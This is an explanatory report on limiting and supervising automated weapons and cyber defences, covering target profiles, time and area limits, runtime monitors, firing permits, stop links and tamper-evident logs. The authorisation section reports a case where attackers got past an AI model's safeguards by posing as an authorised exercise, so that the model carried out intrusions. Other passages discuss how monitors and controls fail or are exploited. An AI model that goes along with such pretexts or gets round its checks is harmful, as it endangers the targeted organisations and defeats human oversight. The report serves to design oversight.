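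A second group of people should play the opponent, seeing only what their own sensors would show them. After a mistaken shot, they would judge whether it was deliberate and decide how to respond. Their decisions would show whether an automatic shot is more or less likely to provoke retaliation than one a person approved. None of the language-model games can show this.

Such a test would need far more people than the earlier ones. Researchers would need about 80 crews in each group to reliably detect a fall in wrong engagements from 40% of exercises to 20%, while Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. Rare failures are even harder to measure, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Software can complete that many runs on its own, but crews cannot, so researchers testing crews would have to measure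 more common warning signs, such as a late order to cease fire.

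## Which limits can be set before a system is switched on?

Before switching on an automated defence, officers set limits on what it may engage, where, for how long, how often, in what surroundings and in which mode. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, found that the right combination depends on the situation, but that forces would always need to combine limits on the weapon, its surroundings and how people work with it.

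### Target type

Officers limit the target type with a profile, a set of ranges for sensor readings such as speed, height and heading. On American ships with the Aegis system, operators enter "doctrine statements", which the U.S. Navy's *Fire Control Systems* describes as automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A hypothetical statement could make the system fire at anything flying below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, towards the ship and without a friendly transponder reply. A target has to meet all four conditions, so each one narrows the profile.

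A suitable target type keeps the same legal status while the weapon is active. An incoming missile is always a military object, as SIPRI points out, whereas a bridge is one only in some circumstances. A small boat's status could change within a day if it carried soldiers in the morning and fish in the afternoon.

The range of targets a weapon can engage tends to widen over its life. The Phalanx gun went to sea in 1980 as a defence against anti-ship missiles, and the U.S. Navy says the current version can also counter helicopters, drones and small fast boats. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote the Russian arms exporter's claim that an upgraded ship's gun, the AK-630M-2, can fire at troops on shore. A navy can accept such an upgrade and still limit automatic fire to missiles by requiring a person to approve shots at anything else.

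A profile that is too broad matches friendly aircraft, as Patriot's did with the Tornado in 2003, while one that is too narrow misses any new weapon that flies differently from those on file. Adjusting the ranges reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better sensors or another source of information.

### Area

The simplest way to limit where a weapon can strike is to fix it in place. Officers can also block off sectors, set a maximum range or mark places it must not strike, such as hospitals. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and normally intercepts only those heading for places it protects.

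An area limit has to cover where the rounds and debris will fall, as well as where the targets are. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett locked onto chaff released by the battleship USS Missouri, and four of the Phalanx's rounds hit the Missouri. Chaff is metal strips that ships release to confuse radar.

The boundary also moves with the ship. A 20-kilometre circle that contains only open sea at noon may contain an airport's approach path by two o'clock, even though nobody has changed a setting. Officers can prevent this by defining the area on a map instead of by distance from the ship, but the ship may then sail out of the area where it can defend itself automatically.

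### Duration

The longer a system runs, the more its surroundings can change after the officer's last check. SIPRI recommends compensating for long running times with narrower profiles and smaller areas.

On many systems the time limit is only an order to leave automatic mode, and such orders lapse easily. According to Hawley, Patriot crews originally had instructions not to use automatic mode at all. The Army used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, liked the results and came to rely on it. An exception for one kind of attack became normal practice without any change to the mode.

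A time limit is harder to forget when a timer inside the weapon enforces it, and landmines provide a precedent. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, agreed in 1996, sets standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and for those laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

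Engineers can test these numbers. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99% of those failures to meet the combined standard of one in 1,000, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testing 29 mines without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the self-destruct mechanism meets its 10% standard. The backup needs about 300 tests without a failure, and testing the combined standard directly would take about 3,000 mines. Separate tests can replace the combined test only if the two features fail independently. Cold weather might make both fail together by stopping a timer and making the battery last longer.

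A similar standard for automated defences could require that at most one unit in 1,000 can still fire on its own an hour after its authorisation expires. Testers could check this without an enemy or a realistic battle, because a timer does not depend on recognising anything.

But the precedent limits only how long a weapon stays active. A mine that meets the standard can still kill a farmer on its first day. States also failed to extend the idea to other mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. In 2006, "active life", the time for which a mine stays dangerous, was still among the most contentious issues in those talks, according to a coordinator's report to the United Nations.

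### Number of engagements

Officers can cap how many times a system fires before someone has to renew its authority. Ammunition sets a physical cap as well. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 75 a second, so it is empty after about 20 seconds of firing.

In March 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which the Israeli army blamed on over-sensitive settings. A cap of four launches would have made someone check before the fifth, though it would not have prevented the first mistaken launch.

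An enemy can use up a cap with cheap decoys and then send the real missile. A cap therefore works better if reaching it returns the next decision to the crew instead of switching the defence off.

### Environment

A force can also keep the wrong objects away from the weapon by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, or by using fences and warnings on land. SIPRI lists four questions about the surroundings: how predictable they are, how well users can observe them, how far users can control them, and how much an enemy can interfere. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) adds that people can tolerate less autonomy as the environment and the task become more complex.

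These measures depend on people outside the battery. On the night Iranian crews shot down flight 752, Iran had not closed the airspace around Tehran, so airliners kept taking off past batteries whose crews were expecting an attack. Warnings can also fail. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes called the Iranian airliner repeatedly by radio and got no answer.

### Operating mode

The mode decides how much a person does in each engagement once the other limits are in place.

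| System and setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Identifies a threat and recommends firing | Fires the gun |
| Phalanx, automatic | Chooses the target, fires and checks the result | Supervises and can intervene |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies the target and prepares the engagement | Authorises each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires unless somebody stops it | Can stop the engagement or abort the missile in flight |
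| Aegis, automatic doctrine statements | Carries out the chosen action when a target meets the conditions | Writes the conditions beforehand and supervises |

Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which a U.S. Army manual describes as automatic or manual. A crew can therefore approve every shot while relying on the computer to identify each target, as in the Tornado shooting. An order that specifies only the engagement mode leaves the identification setting open.

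A mode can also give operators less control in practice than its name suggests. Bode and Watts argue that a person's approval can shrink to a time-limited veto when an air-defence system runs at machine speed. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Aegis doctrine statements allow finer control because officers can permit automatic fire for one kind of target and not for another. The statements are also harder to check, because two that are each sensible may overlap in a way that nobody noticed when entering them.

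### What the limits are worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much these limits can reduce the danger to aircraft that nobody meant to attack. Suppose that 40 friendly or civil tracks an hour cross a battery's area, and that in automatic mode the battery has a 0.0005 chance of wrongly engaging each one. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

tracks an hour × hours × share of the area × chance of error per track

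A full day in automatic mode over the whole area gives 40 × 24 × 1 × 0.0005 = 0.48. Two hours over half the area gives 40 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.02, if the traffic is evenly spread.

| Automatic mode | Tracks exposed | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, whole area | 960 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 2 hours, half the area | 40 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 hours, half the area, error chance 20 times higher | 40 | 0.40 | 33% |

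The tighter limits cut the expected number by a factor of 24 without any improvement in the software. Closing the airspace to nine flights out of ten would cut it by a factor of 10.

The last row matters because crews use automatic mode mainly when they are under attack, and the chance of error is likely to rise then too. Friendly jets may return low and fast with damaged transponders. Jamming can hide their replies, and officers may loosen the criteria for fear of missing a missile. The enemy may also use decoys or false signals. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. An error rate measured in a quiet period is therefore a poor guide to the error rate under attack.

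Errors may also come in groups. The misaligned radar near Tehran would have displaced every aircraft on the screen, not just one in 2,000. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes the battery fire at 20 of the 40 tracks. The expected number of errors is again 0.02, but the result would be a catastrophe instead of a single accident. A cap on engagements is especially useful here. If the system must stop for approval after two shots, and the crew then notices the fault, the expected number falls to 0.002.

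The problem grows when many units run the same software. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that identical weapons in a fleet could all make exactly the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are very unlikely to do.

Limiting automatic fire to short periods can also mean that the system is not in automatic mode when an attack comes. If attacks come without warning and are equally likely at any hour, a system that spends two hours a day in automatic mode will be in that mode for only one attack in twelve. A tight time limit therefore suits a force that gets enough warning to choose the right two hours, while a force without warning does better to narrow the area or the target profile, or to keep other traffic away.

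### The network boundary in cyber defence

Defenders can put the same kinds of limits on cyber defence software. They can list the machines it may disconnect, make each block expire after an hour, and cap the share of the network it may isolate without an analyst's approval. They can also choose whether the software only raises an alarm, asks permission before acting, or acts on its own.

The most important limit is the boundary between the defender's own network and other people's machines. The defender knows what most machines on its own network do and suffers the consequences of a mistake there, but it may not know who owns an outside machine or what depends on it. Attackers often work through computers they have broken into, so software that strikes back may disable a clinic's server in a neutral country while the attacker moves to another machine.

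Even a well-meant program can do damage on other people's machines. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing security update. Its traffic overloaded many networks, including one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Action outside the boundary can usually wait for a person's approval. In April 2021, for example, the FBI got a judge's permission before deleting hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned American servers.

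It can be unclear which machines the AI may act on, because armed forces rent cloud servers and share systems with contractors and allies. A list of permitted network addresses would soon go out of date. A better test is whether the machine's owner has agreed in advance to the specific action, such as disconnecting the machine or deleting a file.

Automatic action can do harm even inside the boundary. An attacker who knows what triggers the software could fake signs of intrusion on a headquarters' own servers so that the software disconnects them. A cap on how many machines the software may isolate limits this damage, as does a list of servers that only a person may disconnect. But an attacker who gets into a server on that list will have longer to use it before someone disconnects it.

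### How tests set the limits

Testing can give a time limit a basis other than an officer's intuition. Testers first run the system on tracks whose identity they know. If it makes no mistakes on *N* friendly or civil tracks, they can be 95% confident that its chance of error is below about 3/*N*. The force then decides how many wrongful engagements it will risk, and calculates:

longest time in automatic mode = accepted wrongful engagements ÷ (tracks an hour × highest plausible chance of error)

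In the invented example, half the area contains 20 tracks an hour. Suppose the force accepts 0.02 expected wrongful engagements each time it uses automatic mode. A clean test on 6,000 tracks supports two hours of automatic mode, because 0.02 ÷ (20 × 0.0005) = 2. A clean test on 600 tracks supports only 12 minutes, and a full day would require a clean test on 72,000 tracks.

Test results are only as reliable as the match between the test and the battle. This is a particular problem for classifiers based on machine learning. If a written rule says "faster than 250 metres a second", testers can try objects just above and just below that speed. In a trained network, the boundary between "drone" and "bird" depends on an enormous number of values that no person can read as a rule. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), a book edited by Schraagen, notes that small changes to an image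 can easily fool an image classifier.

Testing ten conditions, such as weather, terrain and sensor angle, at five settings each would involve nearly 10 million combinations. Testers can try only a sample, so they may miss a combination that makes the system fail, and an enemy needs to find only one. Many classifiers can also assign only labels from a fixed list, so a new type of drone may get a familiar label with a high confidence score.

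The tested conditions should therefore become operating limits. If testers tried a classifier only in daylight, a commander has no good basis for letting it fire on its own at night. Hand-written criteria also fail in unusual situations, as Patriot's did, but people can more easily work out where they will fail.

The people who set the limits must receive the test results. The U.S. Department of Defense specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires ships' manuals to describe what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, including when equipment is damaged or degraded. These descriptions are meant to help supervisors write the ship's doctrine.

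Test results often come too late to change the design. Hawley writes that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is seldom time or money to redesign anything. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded, and proposes certification before the military awards a contract. A check that early could reveal that operators must approve either every shot or none, with no setting in between. It could not measure the error rate of unfinished software, so numerical limits would still have to wait for later tests.

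### When the software changes

An update can make earlier tests obsolete. If engineers change one speed threshold, they can work out which tracks it affects, but retraining a network to recognise a new drone may also change how it classifies some birds, helicopters or older drones. Testers then need to repeat the old tests as well as try the new drone.

Changes to data can be as dangerous as changes to the program. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that its software used to recognise new threats. A flawed check failed to catch the error, and the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An air-defence battery's library of target profiles is a similar file. A force that retests only when the program changes would miss errors in a new library.

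Full retesting takes time, though, and drone makers can change their designs within weeks. One compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one, without giving it control of the weapon, and compare their decisions on live tracks. Another is to release the update with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates. In the invented example, the battery would start with 12 minutes of automatic fire and be allowed its two hours after another 5,400 clean tracks.

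The limits also need revising after use. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) summarises recommendations from a project that consulted 47 experts. The recommendations include continued feedback between users and developers, and adapting or retiring systems that do not perform as intended. Near misses would be valuable evidence because they are more common than accidents, but only if crews report them.

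### What if the enemy learns the limits?

An enemy who knows a system's limits can plan around them. A missile could follow an airliner's route, arrive just after automatic mode ends, or come in behind enough decoys to exhaust the cap. A government can make this slightly harder by publishing only the kinds of limits it uses, keeping the numbers secret, and having officers vary the hours and sectors. But an enemy can still learn a good deal by sending cheap drones and watching how the system responds.

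Removing the limits would not remove this weakness, because an enemy can also exploit a system that fires too readily. The enemy could use false signals to provoke an attack on an airliner, or decoys to make the defender waste missiles. The crew can still shoot at a target outside the limits for automatic fire, so the enemy gains only the time that a person needs to decide.

Officers can reduce what an enemy gains from exploiting a limit by choosing limits that force it to give up an advantage. An enemy can easily fake a transponder code, but a missile that flies like an airliner loses its best protection, which is staying below the horizon. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can see an object at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away. At an airliner's speed of 250 metres a second, the missile would need nearly 29 minutes to reach the ship, so a person would have time to investigate.

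The objection is strongest when an enemy can exploit a limit without slowing down. Suppose officers bar automatic fire in one sector because a ferry route runs through it, and a supersonic missile then comes in low from that direction. On the earlier figures, the ship gets one shot if a person has to approve it and two if the computer decides. With interceptors that work 80% of the time, requiring approval lowers the chance of stopping the missile from 96% to 80%. The officers have to weigh that loss, and the likelihood of such an attack, against the danger to the ferries.

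## How is a running system held inside its limits?

The limits that officers choose beforehand are useful only if something enforces them while the system is running. On older weapons, the crew does most of the enforcing, helped by a few physical stops. For software too complex to test fully, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate and much simpler component that checks what the software is about to do and overrides it if that would break a limit. This approach is called runtime assurance.

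### A monitor and a backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the basic design, known as the Simplex architecture. Suppose that a ship's automatic gun must never point at the sector where a helicopter is landing. The targeting software orders the gun to follow a drone that is flying towards that sector. Many times a second, a monitor uses the barrel's angle and turning speed to check whether the gun could still stop before the edge of the sector. While it could, a switch passes the software's commands to the motor. When the barrel reaches the last point from which it could stop in time, the switch cuts off the software and a backup controller applies the brake.

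The monitor has to act before the gun reaches the edge of the forbidden sector. If the barrel is one degree away and turning towards it at full speed, no command can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out a smaller safe region, from which the backup can always keep the system within its limits.

With this design, engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitor, the backup and the switch, and need not repeat them when they retrain the targeting software to recognise a new drone. But the backup can be hard to prove safe if it is also a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In such designs, the machine accepts a new command only if a safe path would still exist afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last path that passed the check.

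Hobbs and colleagues warn that monitors add parts that can fail, increase the evidence needed for certification and give hackers another way in. They advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would do the job. A monitor can also block a shot that the crew needs. Suppose a faulty monitor blocks every shot at one in 50 real missiles. With three interceptors per missile, each working 80% of the time, the share of missiles that get through rises from 0.8% to 2.8%.

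### The barrier condition

A Simplex switch is abrupt, because either the software or the backup is in full control. A gentler kind of monitor adjusts the software's commands by degrees. It uses a number, *h*(*x*), calculated from the system's current state *x*, such as its position and speed. Inside the limits *h* is zero or more, and at the edge of the safe region it is exactly zero. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

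rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Here *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. The condition means that *h* may fall no faster than *α* times its own value, so *h* can fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once *h* reaches zero. If *h* starts at 100 and *α* is 1 per second, *h* is still at least about 37 after one second and about 5 after three, and it never becomes negative. When a proposed command would break the condition, the monitor typically substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

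### A geofence, worked through

Suppose an interceptor drone guarding a base must not cross a line into an airport's airspace. This kind of boundary is a geofence. The drone flies straight at the line at 30 m/s, takes half a second to respond to a command, and can then slow down by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 metres

The drone must begin stopping 105 metres before the line. At 60 m/s it would need 390 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

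A suitable *h* is the distance to the line minus the distance needed to stop from the current speed. At a steady 30 m/s, *h* falls by 30 metres every second. Braking slows that fall because a slower drone needs less distance to stop. At 30 m/s, each 1 m/s² of braking reduces the rate at which *h* falls by 6.5 m/s. The table shows the least braking the condition requires for a drone still flying at 30 m/s, with *α* set to 1 per second.

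| Distance to the line | *h* | Fastest that *h* may fall | Least braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 95 m | 95 m/s | None |
| 135 m | 30 m | 30 m/s | None, but about to begin |
| 120 m | 15 m | 15 m/s | 2.3 m/s² |
| 105 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 4.6 m/s² |

In practice the drone would have slowed before the last two rows. A larger *α* would let it keep its speed longer and then brake harder.

The guarantee depends on the choice of *h*. If the designers had used the plain distance to the line, the same condition would have allowed 30 m/s until the drone was 30 metres away, far too late to stop. The guarantee also depends on accurate figures for braking and position. If a tailwind cuts the real braking to 4 m/s², a drone that starts to stop at 105 metres crosses the line by 22.5 metres. Any error in its position adds to the overshoot, so designers have to include a margin for both.

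### Evidence from aircraft

The best evidence that a monitor can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter jets from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

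The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the Air Force fielded it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 pull-ups. The Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians servicing its parts in March 2026.

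The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had to win over pilots, one of whom said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers then designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

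Auto GCAS had an easier task than a monitor on an air-defence weapon would have, because the ground does not move, maps show its height, and nobody is trying to disguise it. Pilots also have good reason to leave Auto GCAS on, since it may save their lives. A weapon's monitor needs a stricter rule about who may disable it, because a crew under attack has a reason to switch off a monitor that stops them from firing.

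Monitors can also enforce several limits at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a gradual monitor on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The researchers told the pilot to try to cross a geofence, fly above and below set heights, and exceed 4 g. As the jet neared a limit, the monitor mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the fence. The jet passed all 14 tests, though it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because its controls were more complicated than those in the model. The monitor was supervising a human pilot, so the flights don't show how well it would handle an AI system's mistakes.

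The jet also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. Hobbs and colleagues associate this kind of chatter with the Simplex switch and present gradual monitors as a solution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a fault of gradual monitors, along with the computing they need, and favours Simplex for systems short of time or processing power. Either design can probably chatter if a controller keeps pressing against the limit.

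Experience with AI in control is newer. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. Flights of a stand-in aircraft, the XQ-58, began with basic navigation and safety checks and later progressed to intercepts flown by machine-learning software, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness*. In February 2026 one of the new jets, the YFQ-42A, flew for more than four hours on mission software while an operator on the ground gave it commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* notes that separate software had handled its automatic take-offs and landings. This separation makes it easier to add a monitor between the two sets of software, but doesn't provide one.

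A YFQ-42A crashed that April. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported that the maker's president blamed a newly designed autopilot. If a backup manoeuvre relies on the same autopilot as the mission software, one autopilot fault may disable both, so the backup needs a path to the controls that bypasses the autopilot.

Overriding learned software can also fail to improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two monitors for small drones that had learned to keep apart but had poor satellite navigation. One used a barrier condition to override unsafe commands and brought no measurable gain. It looked only one step ahead and so interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps. The other left the commands alone and gave the software a worst-case estimate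 of the drones' positions, which cut near-collisions by 90%. The drawback of this second method for containment is that it relies on the learned software to respond well and cannot stop it if it doesn't.

### Why lawfulness is harder to check than position

A monitor works best on limits that engineers can write as inequalities, such as "at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft". Limits on position, time and the number of shots fired all take this form. A clock or a counter is simple enough to test thoroughly.

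No sensor measures whether a target is lawful. Under the laws of war, that can depend on whether a person is surrendering, who else is nearby, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The monitor would need software that interprets images to check even the first of these, and that software would make the monitor about as hard to verify as the system it supervises.

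The classifier and its monitor could also make the same mistakes. If a classifier is wrong once in 100 cases and an independent monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, a mistake gets through once in 10,000 cases. If the monitor repeats half of the classifier's errors because it uses the same camera and similar training examples, a mistake gets through once in 200 cases.

Designers can instead have the monitor check simpler facts that usually indicate whether a target is lawful. It could block automatic fire at anything that is climbing or inside a civil air route. Iran Air 655 was climbing inside a civil air route when the Vincennes shot it down, and the ship's computer had recorded both facts correctly. Such a rule would return the decision to a person, who would still have to judge whether the target was lawful, since a hostile aircraft can also climb along an air route.

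Even position data is only as reliable as the sensor that produces it. The Iranian battery that shot down flight 752 had a badly misaligned radar. A monitor using the same radar would have accepted the wrong direction for the airliner, so monitors need a second source, such as the transponder signals that airliners broadcast.

### Authorisation outside the AI system

Since a monitor cannot judge lawfulness, a person has to do it, and the weapon needs a mechanism to check whether that person has given permission. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that this check belongs outside the AI system, at the point where the system acts. Oktenli's main example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers got past an AI model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of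 breaking into about 30 organisations. The same deception would not work on a separate check that never receives the attacker's messages.

The lock could be a small processor in the weapon's firing circuit. An officer issues a digitally signed permit that states the area, the expiry time and the number of shots. When the AI system sends a request to fire, the processor completes the circuit only if the signature is valid, the permit has not expired, the weapon is aimed inside the permitted area and shots remain. The targeting software cannot change the permit. Whether a supplier may add its own restrictions is a question for governments and contracts.

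Oktenli also wants the system to wait a limited time for permission before a serious action, and to abort if none arrives. More serious actions would need stricter approval. A system might move or collect sensor data on its own, but it would need a person's explicit consent to strike near protected civilian buildings.

The earlier example of a supersonic missile shows how long such a wait could be. The missile takes 28 seconds to reach the ship, and the radar uses 5 of those to form a track. If the wait lasts no more than about 8 seconds and the computer handles any second shot, the ship can still fire twice. If the wait is longer, the ship can fire only once, and after about 17 seconds it is too late to fire at all. Against the slower missile, the ship can wait about 77 seconds before it is too late to fire.

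The essay makes its argument without test data, and its proposals do not fully solve a problem it identifies. Oktenli points out that a series of steps can do serious harm even when each looks harmless. An outside check that examines one action at a time would also miss this. It would need running totals, such as the number of shots fired in the past hour or the share of a network that the software has already disconnected. False arguments do not affect the check, but false sensor data can still cause it to make errors.

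For now, the US Air Force keeps people involved in firing from its uncrewed jets. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center) reports that the service retained human oversight of weapon release when a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A has fired the same type of missile from its internal bay.

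### Stop commands and lost links

A stop command should reach the weapon by a route that bypasses the software it has to stop, for example through a switch that cuts the firing circuit. The weapon still needs time to stop. If the switch takes half a second to act, a Phalanx gun fires about 37 more rounds. Crews can order some interceptors to abort in flight, but the debris still falls. A supervisor must also notice a mistake soon enough to give the command.

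If jamming blocks the stop command, the weapon keeps its authority to fire. Designers can prevent this by making that authority lapse unless someone renews it. The control station sends a short signal, or heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the weapon loses its authority to fire when the signals stop, even if jamming is the cause.

It is difficult to decide how many missed signals a weapon should tolerate before it stops. Suppose the station sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and one in ten gets lost at random. A weapon that stops after one missed heartbeat would stop about every 100 seconds. If it waited for three misses in a row, it would stop about once every three hours, but it could run unsupervised for up to 30 seconds. Real interruptions tend to come in bursts, because a hill or a passing storm can block many signals together, so the weapon that waits for three misses would stop more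 often than every three hours.

A weapon that loses its communications link could hold fire, return home, or continue under its last orders until they expire. The US directive requires semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they do not select and attack new targets when communications fail. They may still attack a target that an operator has already chosen.

### When holding fire is not safe

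A safe default is what a system does when authorisation, communication or confidence is missing. Oktenli recommends inaction, which suits an attacking drone because, if it aborts its attack, the target survives and the commander can try again. The essay does not discuss cases where inaction leaves a defender exposed. If a ship holds fire against an incoming missile, for example, its crew may die.

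Auto GCAS also does nothing if a system it depends on has failed. That is reasonable because a pilot is still flying the jet, but when a remote battery stands down, there may be nobody else to protect the ship.

Holding fire whenever the link is lost also lets an enemy disable the defence by jamming. Suppose a remote battery loses its link 20 times a month through ordinary faults and twice because an enemy is jamming it before an attack. The battery would not fire during either attack, even though holding fire looks harmless most of the time because only one outage in 11 comes with an attack. An enemy who noticed this would jam the link before every attack.

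Having the battery default to automatic mode when it loses the link is also dangerous. An enemy can jam the link to switch on autonomous fire, then use false signals to make the battery shoot at an airliner.

A compromise is to let the battery fire automatically during an outage, but within much tighter limits that officers have approved in advance. For example, it might fire at most two shots in ten minutes, and only at low, fast objects heading for the ship. With the earlier invented figures of 20 friendly or civil tracks an hour and a 0.0005 chance of error on each, ten minutes would produce about 0.0017 expected wrongful engagements. This fallback would be worth having if the chance of an attack during the outage exceeded about 1 in 600, assuming that shooting down an airliner and losing the ship were equally bad and that the battery could reliably save the ship. If errors were 20 times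 as likely under attack, the threshold would be about 1 in 30. Both thresholds are lower than the 1 in 11 in the example, though a busy airport nearby could reverse the result.

Different systems therefore need different defaults.

| System | Possible default without authorisation | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking drone | Abort and return | A delay |
| Uncrewed patrol boat | Hold fire, launch decoys and withdraw | Possibly the boat |
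| Crewed ship's own gun | Take orders from the crew on board | Little, because the order travels by wire |
| Remote battery protecting a ship | Brief automatic fire within tighter limits | A weaker defence, or a chance to provoke a mistake |
| Cyber defence software | Keep blocking inside its own network | Little, unless the block itself does harm |

The third row suggests that the simplest remedy is to keep someone with authority to fire on the same side of the link as the weapon. Where that is impossible, the link can use a cable or a narrow laser beam, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio.

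*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more general scheme that would measure human control continuously and restrict a system's autonomy as that control weakens. However, the scheme is based on a constructed scenario.

### Logs that are hard to alter

Logs let people find out whether the other safeguards worked, although they do not stop a weapon. Auto GCAS records data each time it takes over. The inquiry into the Vincennes could contradict the crew's account only because the ship's computer had kept tapes. A useful log would include the permit and limits in force, the sensor data, the software version, the actions the AI system proposed and those the monitor blocked. Records of blocked actions are especially valuable because they include near misses that a crew might not report.

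To make tampering visible, each log entry can carry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who changes an old entry must then also change every later fingerprint. A person who controls the recorder could still rewrite the whole chain, so the system should regularly send its latest fingerprint to another ship or a headquarters. If it sends one every minute, a forger can alter no more than about the last minute of entries without leaving a mismatch. Jamming can delay these messages and an explosion can destroy the recorder, so the system also needs to send copies of the most important entries while it can.

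An unaltered log can still contain false readings. The Tehran battery's log would have recorded the false direction from its radar, and investigators would have needed air traffic control's records to correct it.

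## Can people keep the last word when machines act in seconds?

Firing permits depend on a person to issue them, and stop commands depend on a person to notice the mistake. That person may have so little time or information that the decision is a formality. Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this "nominal" control. Two British defence scientists, Boardman and McNeish, warn in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", much like Enemark's scapegoat.

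### Two conditions for real control

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions, which holds that people control an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process was their own. A severe phobia can make the process unresponsive to such reasons, and brainwashing can mean that the process isn't the person's own. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and from this derives two conditions for the weapon.

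The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to check is to ask whether the gun would hold fire if the object were an airliner, or behave differently if its officers had good reason to spare the target. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. A gun that identifies missiles only by their flight profile has a similar weakness, so it can meet the condition over open sea and fail it near an airport.

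The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for the result. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible because they had earlier chosen to drink and drive.

The same person has to both understand a weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar happened with Patriot, when the Army came to rely on automatic mode despite Hawley's warning.

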